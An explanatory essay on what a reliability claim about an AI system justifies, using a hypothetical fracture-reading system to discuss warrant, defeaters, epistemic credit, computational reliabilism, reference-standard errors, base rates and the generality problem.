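# Warrant and Credit in Human-AI Judgements: What a Reliability Claim About an AI System Supports

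## What reliability, warrant and credit mean

A reliability claim about an AI system is a statement that the system usually gives correct results for a stated task and range of cases. Hospitals, schools and public agencies encounter such claims when they decide whether staff should consult a system in making judgements. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, covers whether the claim justifies believing one of those judgements and who deserves credit when the judgement is correct.

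In an invented example, a hospital buys an AI that reads X-rays for fractures. The developers tested it on 1,000 images, half of which show a fracture, and compared its outputs with a reference standard, the answers they took as correct. The AI was right on 90% of the images. It missed 50 of the 500 fractures and raised a false alarm on 50 of the 500 images without one. A clinician who reads the same images alone is right on 80%. In daily use, the clinician looks at the X-ray, sees the AI's answer and decides.

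### Three claims that people run together

"The system is reliable" is a claim about standalone performance, which is how often the AI is right on its own. "The team is reliable" is a claim about team performance, which is how often the final judgement is right when the clinician works with the AI in a fixed way. "This judgement is justified" is a claim about one conclusion about one patient's wrist. A doctor who tells a patient that her wrist is very probably broken because the software is 90% accurate is using standalone performance to justify a conclusion about her wrist, without considering team performance.

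A reliable AI system does not guarantee a reliable team. For example, an AI might answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, while a clinician working alone answers 800 correctly. If she always copies the AI, she is right 900 times. If she ignores it, she is right 800 times. If she overrules 200 of its correct answers and accepts all its mistakes, she is right 700 times, which is worse than either of them alone. The AI is 90% accurate in all three cases, so inferring the team's accuracy from the AI's requires a further premise about what the user does with its answers.

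A reliable team does not guarantee a justified judgement either. Suppose the hospital found the team right 92% of the time. That figure supports the judgement about this wrist only if the clinician followed the procedure the hospital measured and the measurement covered cases like this one. A clinician who clicks through the last dozen images of a shift without looking has not followed that procedure. If all the test patients were adults, the measurement may not cover a four-year-old's wrist. Even if both conditions hold, the clinician may know something about this image that undermines the judgement's support.

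### Warrant and reliable processes

Warrant is what makes a belief justified. Some philosophers, such as Alvin Plantinga, use the word only for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), almost everyone who writes about how warrant passes from premise to conclusion uses it to mean some kind of epistemic justification. This wider sense, in which warrant comes in degrees, suits AI-assisted judgements better because a clinician needs good support for a diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis amounts to knowledge.

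A person can also have good support for a belief without holding the belief because of that support. A clinician may have a clear fracture line and a matching AI output in front of her, yet believe the wrist is broken only because patients who arrive on icy mornings always seem to have a fracture. Epistemologists would say that she has propositional justification (there is adequate support for the conclusion) but lacks doxastic justification (her belief does not rest on that support).

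The most direct link between a test score and warrant is process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman (1979) reached this view in *What Is Justified Belief?* by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. More reliable processes also give beliefs more justification. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

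Goldman thought the ordinary notion of justification too vague to settle exactly how reliable a process must be to justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold below 100% and presumably well above 50%. Since perfect reliability is not required, a justified belief can be false. For example, a clinician who follows a sound procedure may be justified in her conclusion even when it is one of the procedure's rare errors.

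"Reliable" describes a process, whereas "correct" describes an output. For Goldman, a process is a type, a repeatable procedure that takes certain inputs to certain outputs, and only a type can have a property such as producing truths 80% of the time. A single output is either right or wrong. If a reliable AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the same process produced them all. A stopped clock shows the correct time twice a day but isn't reliable. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply this distinction to people working with AI. They treat the interaction as a process that different qualified people can run many times on different cases, with the task, the AI and the way of working held fixed, and they attribute reliability to that process, never to a single run. Calling one output "90% reliable" is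 shorthand for saying that it came from a process with that record. Which process to count is open to dispute, because the same output can be described as coming from readings of all X-rays, of wrist X-rays, or of wrist X-rays from one machine, and each can have a different success rate.

A test score is also not quite the same as reliability. Goldman spoke of a "tendency" to produce true beliefs, which could mean how often the beliefs are true over the actual long run or across realistic situations that never come up. He deliberately left this vague because people ordinarily assume that the observed, long-run and hypothetical rates are roughly equal. That assumption needs separate justification for an AI system.

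When the clinician relies on the AI, she reasons from one belief to another, and Goldman set a separate condition for reasoning. We can't expect even excellent reasoning to yield truths from false premises, so he required conditional reliability, meaning that enough of the conclusions must be true when the premises are true. The premises must also be justified. A clinician who simply copies the AI moves from "the screen shows *fracture*" to "the bone has a fracture". On the test set, the AI gave that answer 500 times and was correct 450 times, so the step has a conditional reliability of 90% there. Looking at the screen justifies the premise.

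Goldman's theory fits teams badly because he confined the relevant process, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes the workings of a clinician's computer program. Even on his narrow view the AI matters, because its record determines how often the clinician's inference is true. Other reliabilists have dropped the restriction. Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that when one person believes another's word, the justification of the hearer's belief depends partly on the reliability of the speaker's thinking. Ferrario and colleagues count the whole interaction as the process, drawing on computational reliabilism, which applies process reliabilism to beliefs that rest on computer systems whose workings nobody can survey.

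### Defeaters

A defeater is new information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who adds a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" to their coffee and finds that it tastes of salt. The salty taste is a defeater for their belief that the bowl contains sugar, which was justified until they tasted the coffee.

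Defeaters work in two main ways, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates with examples. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. She now has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think her belief is false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor has an undercutting defeater: the widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a good reason to think so. For the clinician who believes the AI's "fracture", a later CT scan showing an intact bone is a rebutting defeater. News that the AI misreads images from the hospital's new scanner is an undercutting one, because it removes much of her reason for thinking the bone is broken without giving her any reason to think it is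 intact. If the fault affects only some of the scanner's images, the defeat is partial and her justification is only weakened.

Defeaters are a problem for the simplest form of reliabilism, as Goldman showed with an example. Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that year are inventions. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents but goes on believing his memories. The memories are genuine and memory is reliable, yet his beliefs no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore required that a belief come from a reliable process and that the person have no other reliable process available which would have led them to give up the belief had they used it too. He counted recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies as available processes, but did not require a search for new evidence. A clinician who read the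 memo about the new scanner last week and has not thought of it since fails the second requirement, while a colleague who never received the memo may meet it.

Later philosophers have found counterexamples to this formula, including cases where one defeater defeats another, as when a second memo announces that engineers have fixed the fault. The idea behind the formula has held up better than its wording. For reliability claims, it means that a good test result supports a judgement only as long as the person judging has no defeater for that support.

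### Whether the believer needs reasons

Suppose a clinician finds the fracture program on a ward computer and believes its output. She has no evidence for or against its accuracy, but it happens to be the 90% system. Is her belief justified?

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, usually understood as reasons she could find by reflection. Externalists hold that facts outside her perspective can also matter. Process reliabilism in its simplest form is strongly externalist, because under it a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable.

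Laurence BonJour's 1980 story of Norman is the classic argument for internalism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour expected readers to agree that Norman's belief is not justified. The clinician on the ward is in much the same position as Norman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* contrasts Norman's case with one from Amia Srinivasan that supports externalism. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she can recall nothing he did that would show it. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour's belief is justified and that she knows her host is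 racist, although she has no reasons to offer.

In the reverse of Norman's case, people have experiences exactly like ours, but a demon produces them, so nearly everything these people believe about their surroundings is false. Internalists find it obvious that they are as justified as we are, although their perception is unreliable. A doctor is in a similar position if she reads a skilfully forged test report showing 90% accuracy for a program that does no better than a coin toss. Many externalists answer that she is blameless, but that being blameless is not enough for justification. Others count a process as reliable if it would succeed in normal conditions, without demons or forgeries.

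No argument has settled the dispute, and several reliabilists, including Goldman in his later work, have moved to mixed theories that require both a reliable process and supporting evidence. A mixed standard suits the assessment of AI systems well, because a sound published test both records the system's reliability and gives readers a reason to rely on it. A clinician who has read and understood the test can therefore satisfy both sides. The two sides disagree about people who benefit from the reliability without seeing the evidence, including many patients.

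### Epistemic credit

Two clinicians each look at an X-ray with a faint fracture. One tosses a coin and writes "fracture". The other notices a thin break in the outline of the bone and writes the same. Both are correct, but only the second deserves epistemic credit, which is the recognition that a judgement is correct because of someone's ability and not because of luck.

Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, contrasts skill with luck using two baseball catches. In the first, Ken Griffey Jr. sprints to the wall, leaps and catches the ball. In the second, he trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. Both catches help his team, but the second is no evidence of his skill. Greco sets three conditions for intellectual credit: (1) believing the truth on the matter has intellectual value, (2) believing it is attributable to the person, and (3)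 the person's reliable abilities are an important part of the explanation of why they got it right.

That last condition separates credit from warrant. Greco borrows an old example in which a man correctly reads three o'clock from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He had good reason to trust his watch, but his belief is true only by coincidence. Something similar can happen with X-rays. The AI mistakes a harmless shadow for a fracture, the clinician reasonably accepts its answer, and the same bone has a real fracture a few centimetres away that neither of them detected. Her judgement that the bone is broken is correct and may well be justified, but no one's skill at finding fractures explains why it is correct. A careful, justified judgement can also turn out wrong, in which case it earns no credit for being correct.

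### The questions an assessor has to answer

A reader can take the following steps, in order, to work out whether a test result supports a human-AI judgement and who deserves credit for that judgement.

1. What grounds are there for calling the system reliable, if nobody can follow its inner workings?
2. How much does an average score over many cases support one particular output?
3. How do the user's decisions to accept or overrule the AI change the error rate, and does the team achieve complementarity, that is, make fewer errors than either the human or the AI alone?
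4. What have trials of people working with AI found when they measured this?
5. Do any of the checks on the system already presuppose that it is reliable? If so there may be a transmission failure, in which a valid inference adds no justification to its conclusion.
6. What may a third party, such as a patient or regulator who took no part in the judgement, believe on the strength of it?
7. If the judgement is correct, does the credit belong to the user, the machine or the team, and in what shares?

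## What justifies calling an opaque system reliable

The developers of the fracture reader say that it is right 90% of the time. Nobody can check each step by which a modern image-reading system reaches its answers, the way a mathematician checks each line of a proof. A hospital assessor therefore has to evaluate the claim some other way, and philosophers disagree about what that could be.

### Epistemic opacity

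Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that the justification of its result depends on. Opacity therefore varies from person to person. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, imagine someone who understands a computer's circuits and writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world". She can justify every step of its execution, so the process is not opaque to her, though it would be to most people.

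Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque if a person, given her nature, could not know all those elements. Durán and Formanek take "could not" in an everyday sense, as a matter of limited time and mental capacity. A person may lack access to the steps because the computer produces and discards them too fast. Or she may have access to them but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time she has. If the fracture reader printed every calculation it performed on one X-ray, the clinician would have access to the steps but still could not survey them.

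A sceptic could therefore argue that if a justified belief in a result requires surveying the steps behind it, and no human can survey them, then no human is justified in believing what the fracture reader shows. Julian Newman blamed bad engineering for the problem. He argued that software built from well-separated modules isn't opaque, because people can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one layer of a system from people working on another.

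Tools that explain single outputs do not remove the difficulty either. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around a prediction and might show that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. A similar tool could highlight the patch of bone that most influenced the fracture reader. The clinician would then know something about how the system reached its answer, but she would still need a reason to think answers formed this way are usually right.

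### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek reject the premise that justification requires surveying the steps. Their formula, adapted from Goldman's, is that if S's belief in p at time t results from m, then S is justified in believing p at t. Here p is a proposition related to the results of a computer simulation, and m is a reliable simulation. Durán later extended the view to machine learning, so in the running example S is the clinician, p is "this wrist is broken" and m is the fracture reader. Opacity does not appear in the formula, because m can be reliable whether or not anyone can follow its steps.

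It also gives no way to tell whether m is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability, mostly outside the computation: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

Verification means checking that a program correctly carries out the model its designers intended, while validation means comparing its results with the world. Confirming that the fracture reader processes images at its specified resolution is verification, and the developers' test on 1,000 images is validation. A system can pass either check and fail the other. For example, a program may faithfully carry out a bad model.

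In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models and check whether they agree, because a result that appears in only one may be an artefact of that model. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model predicted it would reach 5% to 10% more of the population, because that model left out the detailed structure of people's contacts. The predicted timing was therefore more robust than the predicted size. A hospital could likewise compare the fracture reader with a system of a different design, though agreement would be weak evidence of reliability if both had learned from the same wrongly labelled X-rays.

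A history of use is evidence of reliability because people tend to stop using methods that fail. It is weaker evidence when the conditions change. If an AI system has reliably detected fractures in adult wrists at one hospital for five years, that is weak evidence that it will do so in children's elbows at another.

Radiologists contribute expert knowledge when they advise on what the system should look for, or notice that its results fall outside the range they would expect. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source of justification on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and usually give more weight to verification and validation. They think expert knowledge matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They offer no way of measuring how much each source adds.

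### Three types of reliability indicator

Good test results can be poor grounds for belief, as an example in Durán's *Beyond transparency* shows. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorising. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán argues that the network's results did not justify believing that anyone was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and nothing in the network connected facial measurements to a theory of why people commit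 crimes.

A strict reliabilist could object that if the network sorted faces this well in ordinary use, beliefs based on it would be justified, with or without a theory. But a test on one collection of photographs does not establish that it would. Durán doubts that the result would hold on a larger and more varied collection, and points out that developers can manufacture accuracy by selecting data and tuning settings. Background knowledge helps because it gives a reason to expect success or failure beyond the test.

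Durán therefore groups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator", a term for any method, measure or practice that helps to credit a system with reliability.

Technical performance is the type closest to ordinary testing. For the fracture reader, it includes overall accuracy, the rates of missed fractures and false alarms, how the developers collected their images, and how the results change when the images come from a different scanner.

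Another type, which Durán calls computer-based scientific practice, concerns the system's fit with scientific knowledge and standards. The assessor needs to know what the developers counted as a fracture, and whether, for example, an old healed break qualifies. She also needs some assurance that the system responds to bone. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. A fracture reader could make the same kind of mistake if most of its training images of broken wrists came from one emergency department's machine and it learned to recognise the machine. Local medical practice matters too. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement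 of local clinicians. Durán takes this as a sign that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another.

The remaining type is social scrutiny, which covers debate, replication and testing by people other than the developers. In 2020, researchers using the BenevolentAI system proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that it could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The original team largely accepted the concern, while further laboratory work supported the drug. Scrutiny can also show that an accurate output means something different from what its users assume. Durán describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care these patients received, whereas physicians assumed the system was comparing patients under the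 same care. For the fracture reader, scrutiny would mean radiologists elsewhere repeating the test on their own patients and publishing the results.

Durán acknowledges that he does not rank the indicators or explain what to do when they conflict, so an assessor cannot add them up into a score. She can still use them to find what evidence a claim lacks. For example, a claim may have excellent technical results that no outsider has tried to repeat.

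### Whether the user needs reasons

Durán and Formanek want more than simple reliabilism, which they argue doesn't explain why scientists validate their models. Under simple reliabilism, the clinician who finds the program on a ward computer needs no evidence that it is accurate. In Durán and Formanek's two-step account, a person can gain a justified belief by relying on a reliable computation without first showing that it is reliable, but a researcher who claims that a particular verification procedure is reliable must give reasons.

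Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe the resulting justification as a hybrid. The system's actual success rate provides the external part, and the reasons people can give for trusting it provide the internal part. They stress the internal part because people deciding whether to trust a system must rely on their own evidence and can't observe its true success rate directly. They also want the theory to count the user's thinking as part of the process and to set a higher standard when the moral stakes are higher.

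Internalists and externalists can agree that a hospital that claims its system is reliable needs evidence for that claim. Without evidence, the hospital is guessing, even if the claim is true.

### Objections to computational reliabilism

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the view. One concerns warrant transmission and the properties that are supposed to credit a system with reliability. It is unclear how a fact about a test, or about the people who ran it, becomes a reason to believe an output. Durán answers with the example of a microscope, which owes its reliability to the laws of optics used in building and calibrating it, to the observer's knowledge and to a scientific community that can accept or reject her observations. This comparison conflates making an instrument more accurate, as calibration does, with measuring its accuracy,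 as a test on known samples does. Likewise, cleaning up the fracture reader's training images may improve the system, while the 1,000-image test only measures its accuracy. Each method of checking also needs support of its own, which creates a regress, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where it ends.

Alvarado also objects that some of a system's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability, in which case external evidence cannot be enough. Schmidt and Blatt partly agree, since they hold that external evidence reduces the need for transparency but does not remove it. A defender of computational reliabilism can reply that Durán's indicators already cover many internal features, including the choice of architecture, the treatment of data and the concepts built into the system. The view gives up only the demand to follow every step the system takes. This reply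 works, but it makes computational reliabilism less purely "external" than Durán's description suggests.

The last of Alvarado's problems is opacity about errors. When the fracture reader misses a break, it may be impossible to tell why. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl on the same difficulty: the fault could lie in the program, the method or a change in the environment. Durán links these possibilities to the types of indicator, so that a calculation error points to a failure in technical performance and a badly chosen concept to a failure in scientific practice. An investigator can use these links to decide where to look once she knows what kind of error occurred, but opacity often keeps her from knowing that.

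Durán developed that scheme to answer a different objection, from Humphreys, about rare but serious errors. A face-recognition system used by police may be right almost every time and then place an innocent person at a crime scene. The error barely changes the success rate, yet Humphreys held that one such error can be enough reason to stop calling the system reliable. A real case is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose navigation software reused modules that had worked well on Ariane 4. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number the software used to store it.

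Durán replies that the right response depends on the source of the error. If running the system again under similar conditions does not reproduce it, the error may be bad luck and the verdict can stand. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic, and something was wrong with the indicators:

- An indicator may be inadequate for new conditions, as when people start wearing masks in front of a face-recognition system. Users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system.
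- An indicator may be the wrong one, like the accuracy score of the criminal-face network. Users should replace it with a better one and revise their beliefs accordingly.
- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for opioid misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Here Durán relies on scrutiny by physicians and other experts, who may overrule the system.

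This is sensible advice for right after a serious error, and Durán does not expect it to cover every case. Humphreys's point about severity still holds. Two fracture readers might have the same accuracy and each miss 50 of 500 fractures, but one might miss only hairline cracks while the other misses broken hips. An assessor needs serious errors listed separately, whatever theory of justification she holds.

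Smart, James and colleagues (2020) raise a further, moral objection in *Why reliabilism is not enough*. They argue that people who use machine learning are usually reliabilists without realising it, and that reliability cannot supply the moral justification that some uses require. They call for robust human processes that form a moral "wrapper" around the machine's outputs. A computational reliabilist can accept this, because the theory is about when to believe an output, not when to act on it. The clinician may be fully justified in believing that a hip is broken and still have to decide whether to operate on a frail patient who does not want surgery. The objection does succeed against anyone who treats "the system is reliable" as permission to use it.

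### Errors in the reference standard

If the answers in the reference standard contain mistakes, a validation study counts some correct outputs as errors and some errors as correct.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test X-rays are mislabelled, and the fracture reader matched the labels on 900 images. The system was right 940 times if all 40 bad labels are among the 100 disagreements, but only 860 times if they are all among the matches. Its true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 86% to 94%, although it measured 90%. If the system's mistakes and the labelling mistakes are independent, the true figure is about 93.5%, so the test understates it. But a system that learned from the same radiologists who labelled the test may share their mistakes, and then the test overstates its accuracy.

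Label errors become a bigger problem as systems improve. If the labels are wrong on 4% of images and the AI on only 1%, and these errors are independent, the two will disagree on about 4.9% of images, and the AI will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Without this check, the study would have counted the specialists' errors as Astra's.

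In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists audited six widely used physics tests. On the three tests drawn from existing exercises and examinations, the auditors reviewed 152 apparent errors by AI models and attributed only four to the models. The rest came from defective questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because its answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

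That audit had its own bias, because on four of the six tests the physicists reviewed only questions that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on every attempt. On those tests, they could find errors in the answer key that had lowered the model's score, but not errors that had raised it. In physics the omission may matter little, because two people rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident. But a system and a radiologist can easily make the same mistake on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is fractured. A hospital checking its reference standard should therefore have new readers, who have not seen the AI's answers, re-examine the cases where the AI and the standard disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

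### Signs of a badly grounded claim

An assessor can often tell that a reliability claim is weak before she examines any data. She should be wary in the following cases:

- The developers give an accuracy figure but do not name the task, the kinds of patient or the version of the software.
- They cannot explain why the features the system relies on should have anything to do with the condition it is supposed to detect.
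- They adjusted the system after seeing how it did on the test images, or chose the images themselves without saying how.
- The track record comes from a different hospital, scanner or group of patients, and nobody has checked whether it carries over.
- Nobody can say who labelled the test images or how often two labellers disagreed.
- The developers dismiss a serious error as a fluke without trying to reproduce it.
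- Outsiders have not repeated the test, or have no access to what they would need to repeat it.

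## From an average test score to one particular output

Suppose the hospital's assessor has examined the developers' evidence and accepts that the fracture reader is right 90% of the time. The AI then reads one X-ray for a clinician and answers "fracture". In many clinics, the chance that this answer is right would be far lower than 90%.

### Base rates and predictive value

Half of the developers' 1,000 test images showed a fracture. Imagine a walk-in clinic where only 5% of the patients who have an X-ray turn out to have a fracture. That share is the base rate. If the AI makes errors at the same rates as in the test, it catches 90% of fractures and raises a false alarm on 10% of intact bones. For 1,000 patients, the calculation runs as follows:

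1. 50 patients have a fracture. The AI catches 45 and misses 5.
2. 950 patients have no fracture. The AI clears 855 and raises a false alarm on 95.
3. The AI is right about 45 + 855 = 900 patients, so its accuracy is still 90%.
4. It answers "fracture" 45 + 95 = 140 times and is right 45 times, or about 32%.
5. It answers "no fracture" 855 + 5 = 860 times and is right 855 times, or about 99%.

The last two percentages are the predictive values of the AI's answers. On the developers' images, both were 90%. In the clinic, a clinician who believed every "fracture" answer would be wrong roughly two times in three.

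Odds give the same result more quickly. The AI answers "fracture" for 90% of broken bones and 10% of intact ones, so that answer multiplies the odds of a fracture by nine. In the clinic, the odds are 1 to 19 before the AI answers and 9 to 19 afterwards, a probability of 9/28, or 32%. With these error rates, a "fracture" answer is more likely to be right than wrong only where the base rate is above 10%.

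Accuracy stayed at 90% because the AI is equally accurate on broken and intact bones. If it caught 95% of fractures but cleared only 85% of intact bones, its accuracy would still be 90% on the developers' images but would fall to 85.5% in the clinic. A program that answered "no fracture" for everyone would be 95% accurate in the clinic while missing every fracture.

### The generality problem

The AI reading X-rays in this clinic is right 90% of the time overall, but 32% of the time when it answers "fracture". The answer on the clinician's screen is an instance of both processes, reading X-rays and answering "fracture". If the justification of her belief depends on how reliable the process behind it is, someone has to say which process counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

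Conee and Feldman (1998) illustrate the generality problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* with the example of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The events in her eyes and brain belong to countless types of process, including seeing, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last sounds unreliable, but it applies to Smith because a window pane is a solid obstruction. These types have very different success rates, and until reliabilists choose one, their theory can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

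Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle, pick out types whose reliability matches how justified the resulting beliefs seem, and not bring in a different theory of justification by using types such as "belief based on adequate evidence". Without a principle, they argue, reliabilism is like the theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where people decide which type was suitable after the race. A vendor does something similar if it quotes accuracy on adult wrists to one hospital and accuracy on all bones to another, choosing whichever figure is higher each time.

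This difficulty closely resembles the reference class problem in probability theory. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that we can classify an event in several ways, and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of this problem, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many people consider it a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller has proposed treating probabilities about individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this doesn't address the real problem, because a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should guide the belief.

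A natural rule is to use the narrowest class with enough data, but two classes can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose "fracture" answers are right 20% of the time for children and 60% of the time for patients who fell from a height. A child who fell off a ladder belongs to both classes. If the hospital has seen only two such children, it has too little data to calculate a separate figure for them.

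### Replies to the generality problem

Some reliabilists look to psychology to identify the process that produced a belief. Conee and Feldman answer that many types of process are equally real. When a pot of water boils at sea level, the event is a case of boiling water at that pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid. A reliabilist could insist on the most specific type, which includes only cases with exactly the same causes, but then some beliefs that are true only by luck would count as justified. In their example, Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by his "tree number", six, and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the leaf is from an elm. Only elms have leaves that look like this one, so the most specific type of his process never fails, and his superstitious belief would count as justified.

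James Beebe proposed a statistical version, which starts with all the cases that use the same information-processing procedure and divides them by any factor that affects the success rate until no such factor remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dutant and Olsson object that this can reduce reliability to truth, because the division can continue until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. The narrowest class containing the clinician's patient has one member, and the AI's success rate in it is either 0% or 100%.

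Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, defines the type by the full procedure that the believer's mind follows, plus the values of any psychological variables that affect it, such as lighting, which changes how fast and how accurately people see. Lyons accepts that the resulting types are far removed from everyday ones. The definition causes a bigger problem for AI users. A new scanner might double the AI's errors without changing how the clinician thinks, so outputs from both scanners would fall under one type unless the AI's workings also count as part of the process.

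Other philosophers rely on common sense to classify ways of forming beliefs. People mostly agree on how to name things, preferring "dog" to "animal" or "labrador", and Erik Olsson suggests that they classify ways of forming beliefs just as uniformly. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that they converged on the same verbs for how the characters did so. The participants' estimates of reliability also tracked their views about whether the beliefs were justified. But everyday types are broad, and most people would say that the clinician "got it from the computer" both for the answers that are right 32% of the time and for those that are right 99% of the time.

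Bishop (2009) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that giving up reliabilism does not avoid the problem. He describes Sandra, a doctor who must judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree based on blood pressure, age and heart rhythm because she knows it is more reliable than doctors' own judgement. Any good theory should imply that her conclusion is justified because of the tree's record. But her conclusion belongs to many types besides conclusions reached with the tree, so even someone who rejects reliabilism must explain why the tree's record is the one that matters.

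Sandra chose the tree deliberately, but that isn't enough. Bishop compares her with Paula, who does a few thousand sums correctly between noon and 4:55 and spends the next five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. Paula defends these beliefs by saying that they came from whatever process produced her beliefs between noon and five, and that this process is highly reliable.

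Bishop's argument shows that the problem is widespread but does not solve it. Goldman has more recently replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, that we can often recognise that a process is reliable without specifying it. Henry, for example, watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and can tell that her technique is fairly reliable, although he couldn't describe it in detail. This is a fair point about trusting Geraldine, or the fracture reader, in general, but it does not help a clinician choose between 90% and 32%.

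She can choose between them without a complete theory because she knows that the system's answer is "fracture" and that fractures are rare in her clinic. Using the 90% figure would mean ignoring both facts. Learning the base rate gives someone who had been relying on that figure a defeater.

### Ways of narrowing the class

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are calibrated if about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right, and likewise for every other score. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 140 "fracture" answers have a score of 80% and the other 100 have a score of 13%. If the scores are calibrated, 32 of the 40 and 13 of the 100 are right, for the same total of 45. With the scores, the clinician can treat the two groups differently.

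Calibrated scores can still mislead her. A program that gives every patient in this clinic a 5% chance of a fracture is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on the base rate, so a fracture score of 90% that was correct on the developers' images should be 32% in the clinic. And scores that are right for a whole group can be wrong for its parts. If the 40 high scores belong to 30 adults and 10 children, and 29 of the adults and 3 of the children have a fracture, the true figure is about 97% for the adults and 30% for the children.

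Separate results for adults and children would reveal this, but small subgroups give uncertain figures. If the AI is right about 18 of 20 children's wrists, its true success rate on such wrists could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Searching through many subgroups also turns up chance differences. Even if the AI is equally good on twenty groups, about one will look unusual by the common 5% standard. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developers chose their subgroups before they saw the results.

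When two systems disagree about many patients, their scores can be checked against the outcomes for that group. Suppose one system gives each of 200 patients a 70% chance of a fracture and the other gives each of them 30%. If follow-up scans find fractures in 70 of them, or 35%, the first system's scores were badly off for this group. A single patient's score can't be checked this way, because that patient either has a fracture or doesn't.

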